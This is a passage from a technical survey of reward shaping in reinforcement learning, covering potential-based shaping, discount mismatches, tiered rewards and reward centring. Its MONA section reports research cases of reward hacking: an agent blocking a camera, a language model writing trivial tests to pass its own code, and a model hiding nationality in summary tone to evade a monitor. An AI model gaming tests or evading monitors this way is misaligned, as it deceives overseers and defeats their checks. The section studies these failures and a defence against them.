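This equivalence depends on storing the values in a table. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, so training can overwrite an initial estimate before the agent ever visits that state. By contrast, the agent receives shaping rewards on every transition throughout training. With shaping, the network also has to represent Q − Φ instead of Q, which may be easier or harder to fit. Bahrpeyma therefore warns against assuming the equivalence for nonlinear function approximation, or for exploration rules that depend on the absolute level of the values. Wiewiora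 left the case of continuous state spaces open.

### A bad potential

A badly chosen potential can also hinder learning. Suppose the chain's designer sets Φ(s₀) = 10 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. By Wiewiora's result, this is the same as starting an unshaped table with 10 in both entries for s₀ and 0 in all others. With a learning rate of 1, the first step right drops its entry from 10 to 0, because every entry for s₁ is 0. Each decision to stay multiplies the entry for staying by 0.9, so that entry falls to 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on but never reaches 0, and a greedy agent would stay at s₀ forever.

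Through random exploration, the agent eventually reaches the goal often enough that the entry for stepping right reaches its correct value of 0.81. Even then, the entry for staying doesn't fall below 0.81 until the agent has stayed at s₀ 24 times in total. Stepping right was optimal throughout, so the theorem holds, but a training run with a limited budget could end before the agent learns that stepping right is optimal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) also note that a terrible potential can slow convergence and waste exploration, but that the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same.

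Wiewiora cites results showing that, in tasks with a single goal region, an agent whose initial Q-values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal once. The same results show that initial values that are too high reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic environments, because the agent tries something else whenever an action turns out worse than its estimate.

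Even a perfect potential can fail if the learner's initial values don't suit it. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the optimal values of a 25-by-25 grid world as the potential. The agent learned quickly when its initial values were 0, but failed to converge within 100,000 training steps when they were 1 or −1. Starting at 1, the agent lowers its estimate of every action it tries, so it has to try all of them many times. Starting at −1, it raises its estimate of whichever action it tries first above the others, and keeps choosing that action even if it is wrong.

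Their remedy is to add a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state. This leaves the differences between potentials alone but adds (γ − 1)c to each reward until the episode ends. If the ordinary reward per step is r and the table starts at Q_init, they choose

c = r / (1 − γ) − Q_init

In Wiewiora's terms, the equivalent unshaped table then starts at Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ), the potential plus the value of receiving the ordinary reward r forever. An action that raises the potential enough now looks better than an untried one, and an action that lowers it looks worse.

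Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95 and a reward only at the goal. Of the shifts they tried for each set of initial values, only the one from the formula led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. The results were less reliable with a reward of −1 per step, where the formula gives c = −20 if the initial values are all zero. Since terminal states must keep a potential of zero, this shift adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode, even if the episode ends because time runs out. Some runs converged very quickly, while others got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

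They also found that shifts affect learning in DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, even though the exact equivalence no longer holds. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and gets a reward of 1 per step, shifts that lowered the rewards or left them unchanged led to faster learning and a better policy than no shaping. Shifts that raised the rewards kept performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, the best shift added 1 to each non-terminal reward, making it 0.

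Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative for a small improvement when the potential is positive, because the new potential is multiplied by γ before the old one is subtracted. At γ = 0.95 and a potential of 0.5, a step has to raise the potential by more than 0.026 to produce a positive shaping reward. On a 25-by-25 grid, a potential that rises evenly from 0 in one corner to 1 in the other gains only 0.021 per step, so correct moves would produce negative shaping rewards once the potential passed about 0.4. Müller and Kudenko avoid this with a potential that grows exponentially, so that each correct step raises it by the same percentage.

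### Where episodes end

The proof dropped the term γᴺΦ(s_N) because it vanishes in an endless trajectory. In an episode that stops after N steps, the term remains, and the agent's actions affect where the episode stops. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this can change the optimal policy. In the example, an agent chooses between two terminal states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with a reward of 0 whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

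Grześ solves this problem by treating the potential as zero wherever an episode stops. The shaping reward on the final transition then subtracts all the potential the agent has built up, which is why the step from s₂ to the goal in the chain has an added reward of −1. Setting the last transition's shaping reward to zero instead wouldn't work, because the same difference in potential could exist one step earlier.

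The potential must also be 0 when an episode ends at a time limit, even if the agent is in the middle of a maze, in a state that has a potential of 0.7 when the agent passes through it. Programmers can easily miss this because they usually think of terminal states as goals and failures. If the potential is not set to 0 at the time limit, the agent has an incentive to be in a high-potential state when time runs out, whether or not it ever finishes the maze.

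### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential while the agent learns. According to Bahrpeyma, Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the shaping reward at step k is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Here Φₖ is the version of the potential used at step k. The agent gains a state's potential on arrival and loses the same amount on departure, even if the potential of other states has changed in the meantime, so the terms still cancel. If the designer used the old version for the arrival and the new version for the departure, every revision would leave a remainder that depends on which states the agent visits.

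Many algorithms store transitions and learn from them again later, which complicates this pairing. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. Replacing only the arrival term with the latest potential breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both terms with the latest potential gives ordinary shaping with that potential, which is safe. But each revision then changes the learner's reward function, and the theorem doesn't cover how well a neural network learns under these changes. Wiewiora's equivalence also fails for changing potentials, since no single starting table can reproduce them.

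Potentials can also depend on the history of an interaction instead of a single state. *Agentic In-Context Learning*, a 2026 paper on transformers that learn by interacting with an environment, uses such potentials. It requires them to be bounded and equal to zero at the end, and requires the shaping to use the same discount factor as the return. The next section explains what happens when the two discount factors differ.

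### Potentials that depend on the action

Advice often concerns actions, such as "turn right here", so some researchers have used a potential Φ(s, a). The cancellation works as before, but shaping now lowers each action's Q-value by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions. Suppose the true Q-values of two actions are 1 and 0.9 and their potentials are 0.5 and 0. The shaped Q-values are 0.5 and 0.9, so a greedy agent picks the wrong action. It has to add Φ(s, a) back to each Q-value before it chooses.

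*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that a published method got this wrong. The method converts arbitrary advice into an action-dependent potential, which it learns during training. The amount left over after the cancellation is the current potential, which is no longer zero. The argument for the method used the initial potential instead, and concluded that if this was zero, the agent had nothing to add back. Bad advice could therefore change the optimal policy.

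Behboudian and colleagues added the missing correction and found that good advice no longer made learning faster. They proposed a simpler method that biases the agent's choices towards the advice early in training and gradually reduces the bias to zero.

### When nothing is left to learn from

The same cancellation that preserves the optimal policy can remove the benefit of shaping, depending on how the algorithm uses rewards. In REINFORCE, shaping subtracts Φ(s), the potential of the state in which the agent acted, from the return that follows the action. Φ(s) therefore acts as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged.

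Shaping has no effect on GRPO if the algorithm scores each response by its total return and the potential is zero at the end of the response. Shaping then lowers every response's score by Φ(s₀), which is the same across a group because all its responses start from the same prompt. The group's mean falls by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. If every response in the group fails, all the advantages are still zero, even if some came much closer to succeeding.

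Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, have a similar problem. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods that guarantee such bonuses don't change which policies are optimal. The tests used the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare. One method gives the bonuses during the episode and subtracts them all at the last step. Another gradually reduces them, as Behboudian and colleagues proposed. None of the three did better than the plain bonus, which has no such guarantee.

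Forbes and colleagues then built a method that adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is best. The total bonus can still depend on what the agent does, which potential-based shaping rules out. Their method outperformed the unadjusted bonus. However, the ideal version needs the optimal values. In practice, an agent uses its critics' estimates of those values, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are.

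### Potentials from vision and language models

Recent work uses pretrained models to judge an agent's progress, so the designer doesn't have to write a potential by hand. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) show a small vision-language model two images of a robot at work and ask which is closer to the goal. They fit a preference model to the answers and turn its scores into a potential between 0 and 0.9.

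This design keeps the guarantee because the potential is zero in terminal states and the algorithm recomputes the stored shaping rewards with the latest potential after each revision. The upper limit of 0.9 ensures that reaching the goal, which gives a reward of 1, remains worthwhile after the final transition subtracts the potential.

Müller and Kudenko trained simulated robot arms on seven tasks, with five runs per method in the main comparisons. With only the goal reward, many runs never reached the goal by chance and learned nothing. With shaping, all runs on the button-pressing and window-opening tasks approached the optimal policy within the first 200,000 steps. Shaping also helped in a simulated kitchen, but learning there was slower and less reliable. Because many unshaped runs never succeeded, the results can't be summarized as a single speed-up factor.

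Noisy preference judgements are evidently much less likely to interfere with learning when used as a potential than when added directly to the reward. An earlier method that adds the preference model's scores to the reward did about as well as shaping on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others. On button-pressing, shaping led to faster learning than a reward that experts had designed for the task, even though the vision-language model's labels were only 59% accurate.

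To test the effect of bad labels, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with an artificial judge of known accuracy. Learning became more efficient once accuracy reached 60%. Below 50%, the agents tended to do worse early in training than agents trained without shaping. But they eventually learned the task even when every label was wrong, which is consistent with the theorem.

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) ask a language model to score progress towards a current subgoal, and argue that this preserves the optimal policies however wrong the scores are. Their implementation doesn't quite satisfy the conditions for this guarantee. In a three-state example with a potential of 1 everywhere, they report that the optimal value falls from 0.9 to 0.71. If the terminal state's potential were zero, the value would fall to −0.1. The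 difference of 0.81 is the terminal state's discounted potential. The nonzero terminal potential didn't change the best policy in their example, but Grześ's counterexample shows that it can in others.

A larger problem arises when the subgoal changes. Their formula scores the agent's arrival in a state against the old subgoal and its departure from that state against the new one, so the two terms no longer cancel. If the agent has just completed the old subgoal, the arrival score is close to 1 and the departure score may be close to 0. The agent keeps most of the difference as a bonus for completing the subgoal, whether or not that subgoal helps with the task. Scoring the arrival against the new subgoal as well would restore the cancellation. The experiments don't show whether shaping speeds up learning, because Hounwanou and colleagues switched it off during training to save computing time.

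Two other groups, working on agents built on language models, give up the guarantee. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a pretrained model to place the agent's progress on an ordered list of milestones for each task. The models they tested could tell which of two situations was further along 93% of the time and identified the right milestone 75% of the time. The change in potential at each step becomes a reward for that step, but the return discounts later steps more steeply than the shaping formula does. The potentials of intermediate situations therefore don't cancel, and an agent gains from making progress early. In two simulated environments, this method achieved higher success rates than GRPO with outcome rewards alone in every configuration they tested.

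*Tev* (2026) keeps the potential at the end of the episode and states that this changes the objective. A successful attempt earns 1.25, and a failed one earns up to 0.25 depending on how much of the task the agent completed. Failed attempts in a GRPO group therefore receive different scores, so the agent can learn even when every attempt in the group fails.

Every success still ranks above every failure, but a policy that succeeds more often can have a lower average reward. Suppose one policy succeeds in 10% of attempts and makes no progress in the rest, for an average reward of 0.125. Another never succeeds but always completes 60% of the task, for an average of 0.15, so training would favour it. *Tev* includes a bound on when such reversals can happen.

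## Discounting and how far ahead a learner must look

Potential-based shaping is safe because the potentials cancel along a trajectory, which happens only if the shaping formula and the learner use the same discount factor. Suppose an agent that discounts at 0.9 can walk back and forth between state A, with a potential of 0, and state B, with a potential of 10. From A it can also step to a goal that gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. The designer forgets the γ in the shaping formula and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward.

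| | Shaping without γ | Shaping with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| B to A | −10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |
| First loop, discounted | 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Looping forever | 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 | 0 |

Stepping straight to the goal is worth 5 in both columns because A and the goal both have potential 0. Without the γ, looping is worth 5.26, so the agent never goes to the goal. The mistake is easy to overlook because the two shaping rewards, 10 and −10, sum to zero before discounting.

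If the formula uses γ′ and the learner uses γ, the shaping reward splits into two parts:

γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is correct shaping. The rest is a bonus for entering a high-potential state, which here is 0.1 × 10 = 1 for every arrival at B. If γ′ is too small, the bonus becomes a penalty. For example, if a designer writes 0.9 into the shaping code and later trains the agent with 0.99, the agent receives a penalty of 0.9 for each arrival at B. Practitioners often tune the discount factor, so this can happen without anyone editing the reward.

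### Inferring rewards with the wrong discount

The same mismatch causes trouble in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The observer has to assume a discount factor for the person or system they observe. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how much harm a wrong assumption can do.

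In one example, an agent can go from s₀ to s₂ directly, for a reward of 1, or through s₁, for no reward. A second reward function adds 180 to the reward for the step into s₁ and subtracts 200 from the reward for the step out of it. At γ = 0.9 these changes cancel (180 − 0.9 × 200 = 0), so the direct route is still better. At γ = 0.89 the detour has a return of 180 − 0.89 × 200 = 2, so it beats the direct route. Someone who observes an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can't tell the two reward functions apart, even though their optimal routes differ at 0.89.

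Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in every environment where actions make a difference. They measure the distance between rewards from 0 (the same policy ordering) to 1 (the opposite ordering). If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to lie closer than 0.5 to the true one. Almost all rewards lie about that far from any given one, so in the worst case the inferred reward may be no better than a random guess. The result covers optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy behaviour. By contrast, assuming the wrong temperature for a Boltzmann-rational agent does not change the inferred policy ordering, because it only rescales the reward.

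This is a worst-case result, and the worst case is extreme. In the example, exploiting an error of 0.01 requires subtracting more than 100 times the reward at stake, and a smaller error would require subtracting more. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out such rewards in advance might help, provided the true reward isn't among them. But they also point out that estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely, so errors in practice could be much larger than 0.01.

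### Action gaps and subjective discounts

Even with the right discount factor, equivalent rewards can require different amounts of lookahead. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) study this in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* using two quantities. The *action gap* is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. The *subjective discount* of a reward function, for a given target policy, is the smallest discount factor γ̃ such that the policy is optimal at every discount factor from γ̃ up to the real one. If the subjective discount is low, a short-sighted agent would still behave correctly.

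In the five-cell world, "always move down" is optimal at any discount factor above 0. But the action gap in the top cell s₁ is γ², which falls from 0.81 at γ = 0.9 to 0.01 at γ = 0.1. Sowerby and colleagues therefore also require an action gap of at least 0.01, so the subjective discount of this reward is 0.1. After shaping with the optimal values, every correct move gets a reward of 0 and every wrong move gets a negative reward, so the subjective discount is 0.

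Shaping leaves all advantages unchanged, so it doesn't change the action gaps at the real discount factor. Two rewards with the same policy ordering can therefore differ in those gaps only by a scale factor, though their subjective discounts can differ much more.

To find good rewards, Sowerby and colleagues fix the target policy and a value of γ̃, and then solve this problem:

- choose the rewards so as to maximise δ
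- in every state, the target action must be at least δ better than any other action, at both γ and γ̃
- every reward must lie between −1 and 1

With the policy fixed, each Q-value is a weighted sum of rewards, so this problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. The rewards need limits because multiplying them all by a large number would otherwise make δ arbitrarily large.

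They first tested the idea on a small grid with a goal and a lava cell, where moves sometimes slip sideways. Of about 10 million random reward functions, only 5,000 made the target policy optimal. They ran Q-learning on these for 10,000 steps and counted how often the action with the highest estimated value matched the target policy. The counts varied widely. Q-learning reliably learned fast from rewards with low subjective discounts, though the correlation between subjective discount and learning speed was imperfect.

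The linear program reduced the subjective discount to nearly zero, from about 0.55, the lowest that random search had found. The gain in learning was modest. One of the program's rewards led to 88,364 correct choices in 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for the standard reward on this grid. Learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount rather than at the lowest.

### Step penalties, subgoals and dense rewards

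Most of these rewards share only a target policy, but one experiment compares rewards that share much more. In it, an agent starts at the left end of a 60-state chain and has to reach the right end, with γ = 0.95.

| Reward | At the goal | In every other state | Smallest action gap | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0024 | None, as the gap is below 0.01 |
| Action penalty | 0 | −1 | 0.0485 | 0.925 |
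| Combination | 1 | −1 | 0.0509 | 0.924 |

The goal reward, the action penalty and their combination rank trajectories and policies identically, because their returns are positive affine transformations of one another. With γ = 0.95, an agent that reaches the goal after N steps gets a return of γᴺ under the goal reward, −(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) = 20γᴺ − 20 under the action penalty, and 21γᴺ − 20 under the combination. Yet Q-learning was much slower with the goal reward than with the other two.

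Sowerby and colleagues, following a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons, attribute this to exploration. When the agent learns from the goal reward and its value table starts at zero, it wanders at random until it first reaches the goal. By Wiewiora's equivalence, penalizing each step helps in the same way as high initial values. In the units of the goal reward, the penalty has the same effect as starting the table at 1, which is at least as high as any return the agent can get.

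So the subjective discount doesn't explain this difference. Multiplying the goal reward by 20 would lower its subjective discount to about 0.917, below that of the action penalty. But ε-greedy Q-learning starting from a table of zeros would behave as before, because it responds only to the order of the estimates.

Sowerby and colleagues conclude from their experiments that penalising each step works better than rewarding only the goal. They also conclude that rewards for subgoals should rise as the agent gets closer to the goal, and that a dense reward, which gives every state its own value, helps only if the designer chooses the values carefully.

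For the second point, they placed a subgoal at every third state of the chain. When all subgoals gave −0.7 and other states gave −1, the subjective discount was about 0.95, and the agent learned more slowly than with the combination reward, which has no subgoals. With a rising series of subgoal rewards from the linear program, the subjective discount was 0.82, and the agent learned significantly faster than with the constant subgoal rewards. For the third point, the program's dense reward had a subjective discount of 0.21. A second dense reward, chosen to have an action gap near zero, did much worse.

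### Tiered Reward

The linear program needs the transition probabilities and the target policy, so a designer who can run it has usually solved the task already. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, propose a rule that needs only a sorting of the states into tiers from worst to best. With three tiers (obstacles, background and goals), the rewards must satisfy

r_obstacle < r_background / (1 − γ) < r_goal

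The middle term is the return from wandering in the background forever. Reaching a goal has to be better than that, and hitting an obstacle has to be worse.

Zhou and colleagues prove that every optimal policy under such a reward is *Pareto-optimal*. No other policy does at least as well at every time step, on both the probability of having reached a goal and the probability of having avoided obstacles, and better on one of them at some step. Putting the three rewards in the right order doesn't ensure this. Of 1,000 random reward functions for the lava grid that put lava below background and background below goal, 90.5% led to policies that another policy dominated. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of −1 for lava and −0.9 for each background state makes entering the lava preferable to wandering forever, which has a discounted total of −9.

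The rule also depends on the discount factor. A lava reward of −2 and a step reward of −0.1 satisfy the left-hand inequality at γ = 0.9, where wandering forever has a return of −1. At γ = 0.99 that return is −10, and the guarantee no longer applies.

With more tiers, each tier's reward has to be more than 1/(1 − γ) times as negative as that of the tier above. At γ = 0.9, four tiers could have rewards of −111, −11, −1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues tested six tiers on the four-flag grid that Ng and colleagues had used for shaping. Q-learning was faster with the tiered reward than with an action penalty, even when the penalty was combined with shaping that used the tier values as potentials.

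The agent learned orders of magnitude more slowly with the shaped version when the table started at zero. The potentials are negative, so an agent that stays in the tier with −11 receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−11) + 11 = 1.1. This exceeds the step penalty of 1, so actions the agent has already tried look better than untried ones. Very high initial values removed most of the slowdown, but the agent still learned faster with the tiered reward.

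The tiered reward also led to the fastest learning overall with PPO in three visual grid worlds. More tiers usually helped, but in one of these worlds performance fell with more than five. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to rescaling the rewards to between −1 and 0, which left the upper tiers almost indistinguishable. A tiered reward and an action penalty can rank policies differently, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of the reward's numbers from the effect of changing the objective.

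### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measure lookahead by how much search a simple algorithm needs. At each step, the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, completes each one m times with random moves, and commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes

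T² · Aᵏ · m = T² · A^(k + log_A m)

steps of experience. The *effective horizon* H is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy.

If only one sequence of T actions earns any reward, H is about T, and the search is infeasible for long episodes. If every correct action earns a reward of 1, H barely depends on T. Giving those same rewards as one sum at the end of the episode doesn't change H, because the random completions run to the end and receive the whole sum.

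To test whether H predicts real training, Laidlaw and colleagues built complete tables of states and transitions for 155 deterministic environments, mostly Atari games and levels of other benchmarks. In about two-thirds of them, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would have the highest value if all later moves were random. PPO solved 80 of the 104 environments with this property and 15 of the 51 without it. Across the environments that each algorithm solved, bounds based on H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed and 0.74 with the amount DQN needed.

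The effective horizon predicted the effect of shaping less well. In 77 shaped versions of grid environments, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Laidlaw and colleagues say the measure accurately captures these changes, which seems too strong. An older measure that ignores rewards beyond a planning window had a correlation of 0.20 for PPO but 0.70 for DQN.

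The definition of H suggests a reason, which is that shaping lowers the return of every completion from a given state by the same amount if the potential is zero at the end of the episode. The search algorithm then makes the same choices, so H can't change. Any predicted change must come from potential left over at the end or from the approximations used to calculate H. A learner such as DQN, which builds its estimates from the next reward and the next state's value, can still benefit from receiving the information earlier.

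### Shaping with a lower training discount

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that shaping alone doesn't necessarily speed up learning. Even with perfect potentials, an ordinary algorithm still tries to work out the long-term consequences of each action, because nothing in its settings indicates that the next reward is enough. They therefore lower the discount factor too. Given a guess h(s) of each state's optimal value and a number λ between 0 and 1, the agent learns from

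reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), discount factor: λγ

The added term equals the bonus left over when someone shapes with γ and trains with λγ. In the loop example, that bonus ruined the policy. Here it stands in for the future rewards that the lower discount factor removes. At λ = 0 the agent considers only one step, and at λ = 1 it faces the original problem. Cheng and colleagues raise λ during training, so the agent learns quickly at first and the bias from a poor guess fades later.

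A chain of ten states, where the best policy at γ = 0.9 is always to move right, illustrates the trade-off. Halving the discount factor without a guess made the agent short-sighted. When h was set to the values of a random policy, the agent found the best policy even at λ = 0.5. It failed to do so when h was set to the values of the short-sighted policy, although that policy earns more from the start state than random moves do. The result depended on whether h rose and fell along the chain in the same way as the optimal values.

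### MONA: a shorter horizon to prevent reward hacking

Cheng and colleagues eventually restore the original objective, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) shorten the horizon permanently in *MONA* because they want to change which policies rank highest. They address *multi-step* reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later payoff that the designers didn't intend. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. This amounts to setting γ = 0 and relying on the overseer for foresight.

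In Camera Dropbox, the simplest environment in the MONA paper, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole. Each box that goes in gives a reward of 1, and a camera ends the episode when it detects one going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both and get the reward twice. Under ordinary training, the second reward makes blocking the camera worthwhile. Under MONA, that reward comes too late to count towards the blocking action, and the overseer doesn't approve of blocking.

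Two other experiments used language models from Google's Gemini family. In one, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times and code that returned a constant. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. In the other, a model summarised loan applications and then made decisions from its own summaries, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Unlike the MONA model, the ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary and scored higher than is possible without that information.

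A shorter horizon could reduce hacking simply because the agent never discovers the hack. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Camera Dropbox by starting MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack and took about as many steps to learn the intended behaviour as an agent starting from scratch. Since it already knew the hack, it must have stopped because the new objective removed the incentive to hack, not because it failed to explore.

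MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. If the approval equals the optimal future value under the original reward, MONA learns a policy that is optimal for that reward, which in Camera Dropbox means blocking the camera. In the loan task, hacking returned when the approval came from letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer, without using the plan's actual results.

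MONA rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and it doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. Its developers thought in 2025 that it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring more reward. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published result and also tested replacing a perfect overseer's approval with a trained classifier's. The check used the original team's released data, so it confirms their figures but isn't an independent training run. Ordinary PPO hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases, while MONA never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

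With learned approval, Heath's best run also showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack, so the experiment can't yet show whether learned approval is safe.

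## Adding a constant to every reward

In the 60-state chain of the previous section, subtracting 1 from every reward turns the goal reward into the action penalty. This made Q-learning much faster without changing the ranking of policies. But adding a constant can also change the ranking, depending on how episodes end, and its effect on training depends on the algorithm.

### When the ranking survives

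Suppose a designer adds c to every reward. If the task never ends, every return rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

and no ranking changes. The shift is a special case of potential-based shaping. If every state has the potential Φ = −c/(1 − γ), then γΦ − Φ = c on every transition.

The ranking also stays the same if each episode contains exactly one reward, as when a language model receives a single score per response, because every return then rises by c.

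The trouble starts when the agent's actions affect the length of the episode. An episode of N steps gains c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), so a positive constant pays the agent for surviving and a negative one pays it for finishing. In the five-cell world with γ = 0.9, the returns from the top cell s₁ are:

| Behaviour | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = −0.2 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk down to the reward | 0.81 | 1.35 | 0.27 | −0.55 |
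| Toss a coin in every cell | 0.17 | 0.66 | −0.32 | −1.05 |
| Leave through the top | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Pace up and down forever | 0 | 2 | −2 | −5 |

The agent does best by never finishing when c = 0.2, and by leaving at once with nothing when c = −0.5. Walking down remains optimal for any c between about −0.47 and 0.11, but the order of the worse policies can change within that range. For example, at c = −0.2, leaving through the top beats tossing a coin.

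A designer can keep the shift and avoid these side effects by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The last transition then adds c/(1 − γ) instead of c, which is 2 when c = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. This equals the discounted total that the constant would have added if the episode had continued forever, so the agent no longer gains by delaying. In the 60-state chain, a plain shift was safe because the agent could end an episode only by reaching the goal, and a step penalty gave it another incentive to get there quickly.

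### Optimistic and pessimistic starting values

A value-based learner has to learn the level of the Q-values as well as the differences between them. In an endless task, adding b to every reward raises all the optimal Q-values by b/(1 − γ), but the learner's estimates usually still start near zero. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that a positive shift is therefore equivalent to starting with estimates that are too low, and a negative shift to starting with estimates that are too high. At γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.1 from each reward raises the initial estimates by 10 relative to the optimal Q-values.

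When values are stored in a table, this follows from Wiewiora's proof that shaping is equivalent to changing the initial values. Sun and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks, where a constant is easier to handle than a general potential. The constants cancel in the error term, as the potentials did in Wiewiora's proof, so the network learns exactly as it would if it were trained on the original rewards and b/(1 − γ) were always subtracted from its output.

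Optimistic estimates encourage exploration by making actions look attractive before the agent has tried them, as high initial values do in tabular methods. Curiosity bonuses, by contrast, take effect only after the agent has reached something new. Sun and colleagues tested this in a maze with the start in one corner, the goal in the opposite corner and a reward of 1 only at the goal. Q-learning with a negative constant added to every reward learned much faster than with ε-greedy exploration alone, and also beat a method that gives bonuses for rarely visited states. Its Q-values still came close to the optimal ones.

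Pessimism is useful in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't test its guesses, because the network can overestimate actions missing from the data. After a positive shift, the estimates for recorded actions rise towards their new, higher values, while those for unfamiliar actions tend to rise less. Sun and colleagues report that this improved existing offline algorithms. For continuous control, they trained several value functions with different constants to balance exploration against caution, and this method learned from less experience than the baselines.

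The same reasoning applies to Random Network Distillation, a popular curiosity bonus. The bonus is the size of the difference between two networks' outputs, so it is never negative and raises rewards, which discourages exploration in a value-based learner. Subtracting a constant markedly improved the results.

### Removing the average reward

A large offset can also get in the way. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, study endless tasks and split the value of a state under a policy π into

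V(s) = r(π)/(1 − γ) + (relative value of s) + (an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1)

where r(π) is the average reward per step. The first term is the same in every state, so it has no bearing on which action is best, but the learner must still estimate it.

Their example is a loop through three states, A, B and C, with a reward of 3 for the step from A to B and 0 for the other steps. The average reward is 1 per step, so each centred value is the ordinary value minus 1/(1 − γ).

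| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at γ = 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 |
| Value at γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Centred value at γ = 0.8 | 1.15 | −1.07 | −0.08 |
| Centred value at γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

At γ = 0.99, a 1% error in the estimate for A is as large as the difference between A and C. Adding a constant c to every reward shifts every value by c/(1 − γ), or 100c at this discount factor, but does not change the centred values.

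Naik and colleagues therefore keep a running estimate of the average reward and subtract it from each reward before the update. They first tested this on predicting values in a row of seven states, with 50 runs of 50,000 steps per setting. Without centring, the error started at about r(π)/(1 − γ) and took much longer to fall, especially at γ = 0.99, but it eventually reached the same level as when they subtracted the exact average. Subtracting the running estimate reduced the error much faster but left a slightly higher final error, because the estimate kept changing.

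A running average of the rewards reflects the policy that collects the data, which may not be the policy the agent is learning about. Naik and colleagues' second method corrects for this by updating the average with the same error term that updates the values. With this method, Q-learning performed well on a queueing problem even as γ approached 1, while ordinary Q-learning got worse. When they added a constant to every reward in a problem, the standard methods did much worse and the centred ones were unaffected.

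This result differs from the one in the maze, where moving the rewards away from zero helped because the learner needed a reason to try new actions and optimistic estimates gave it one. In the endless tasks, rewards were plentiful, and the learner lost time estimating a large number that didn't affect its choices.

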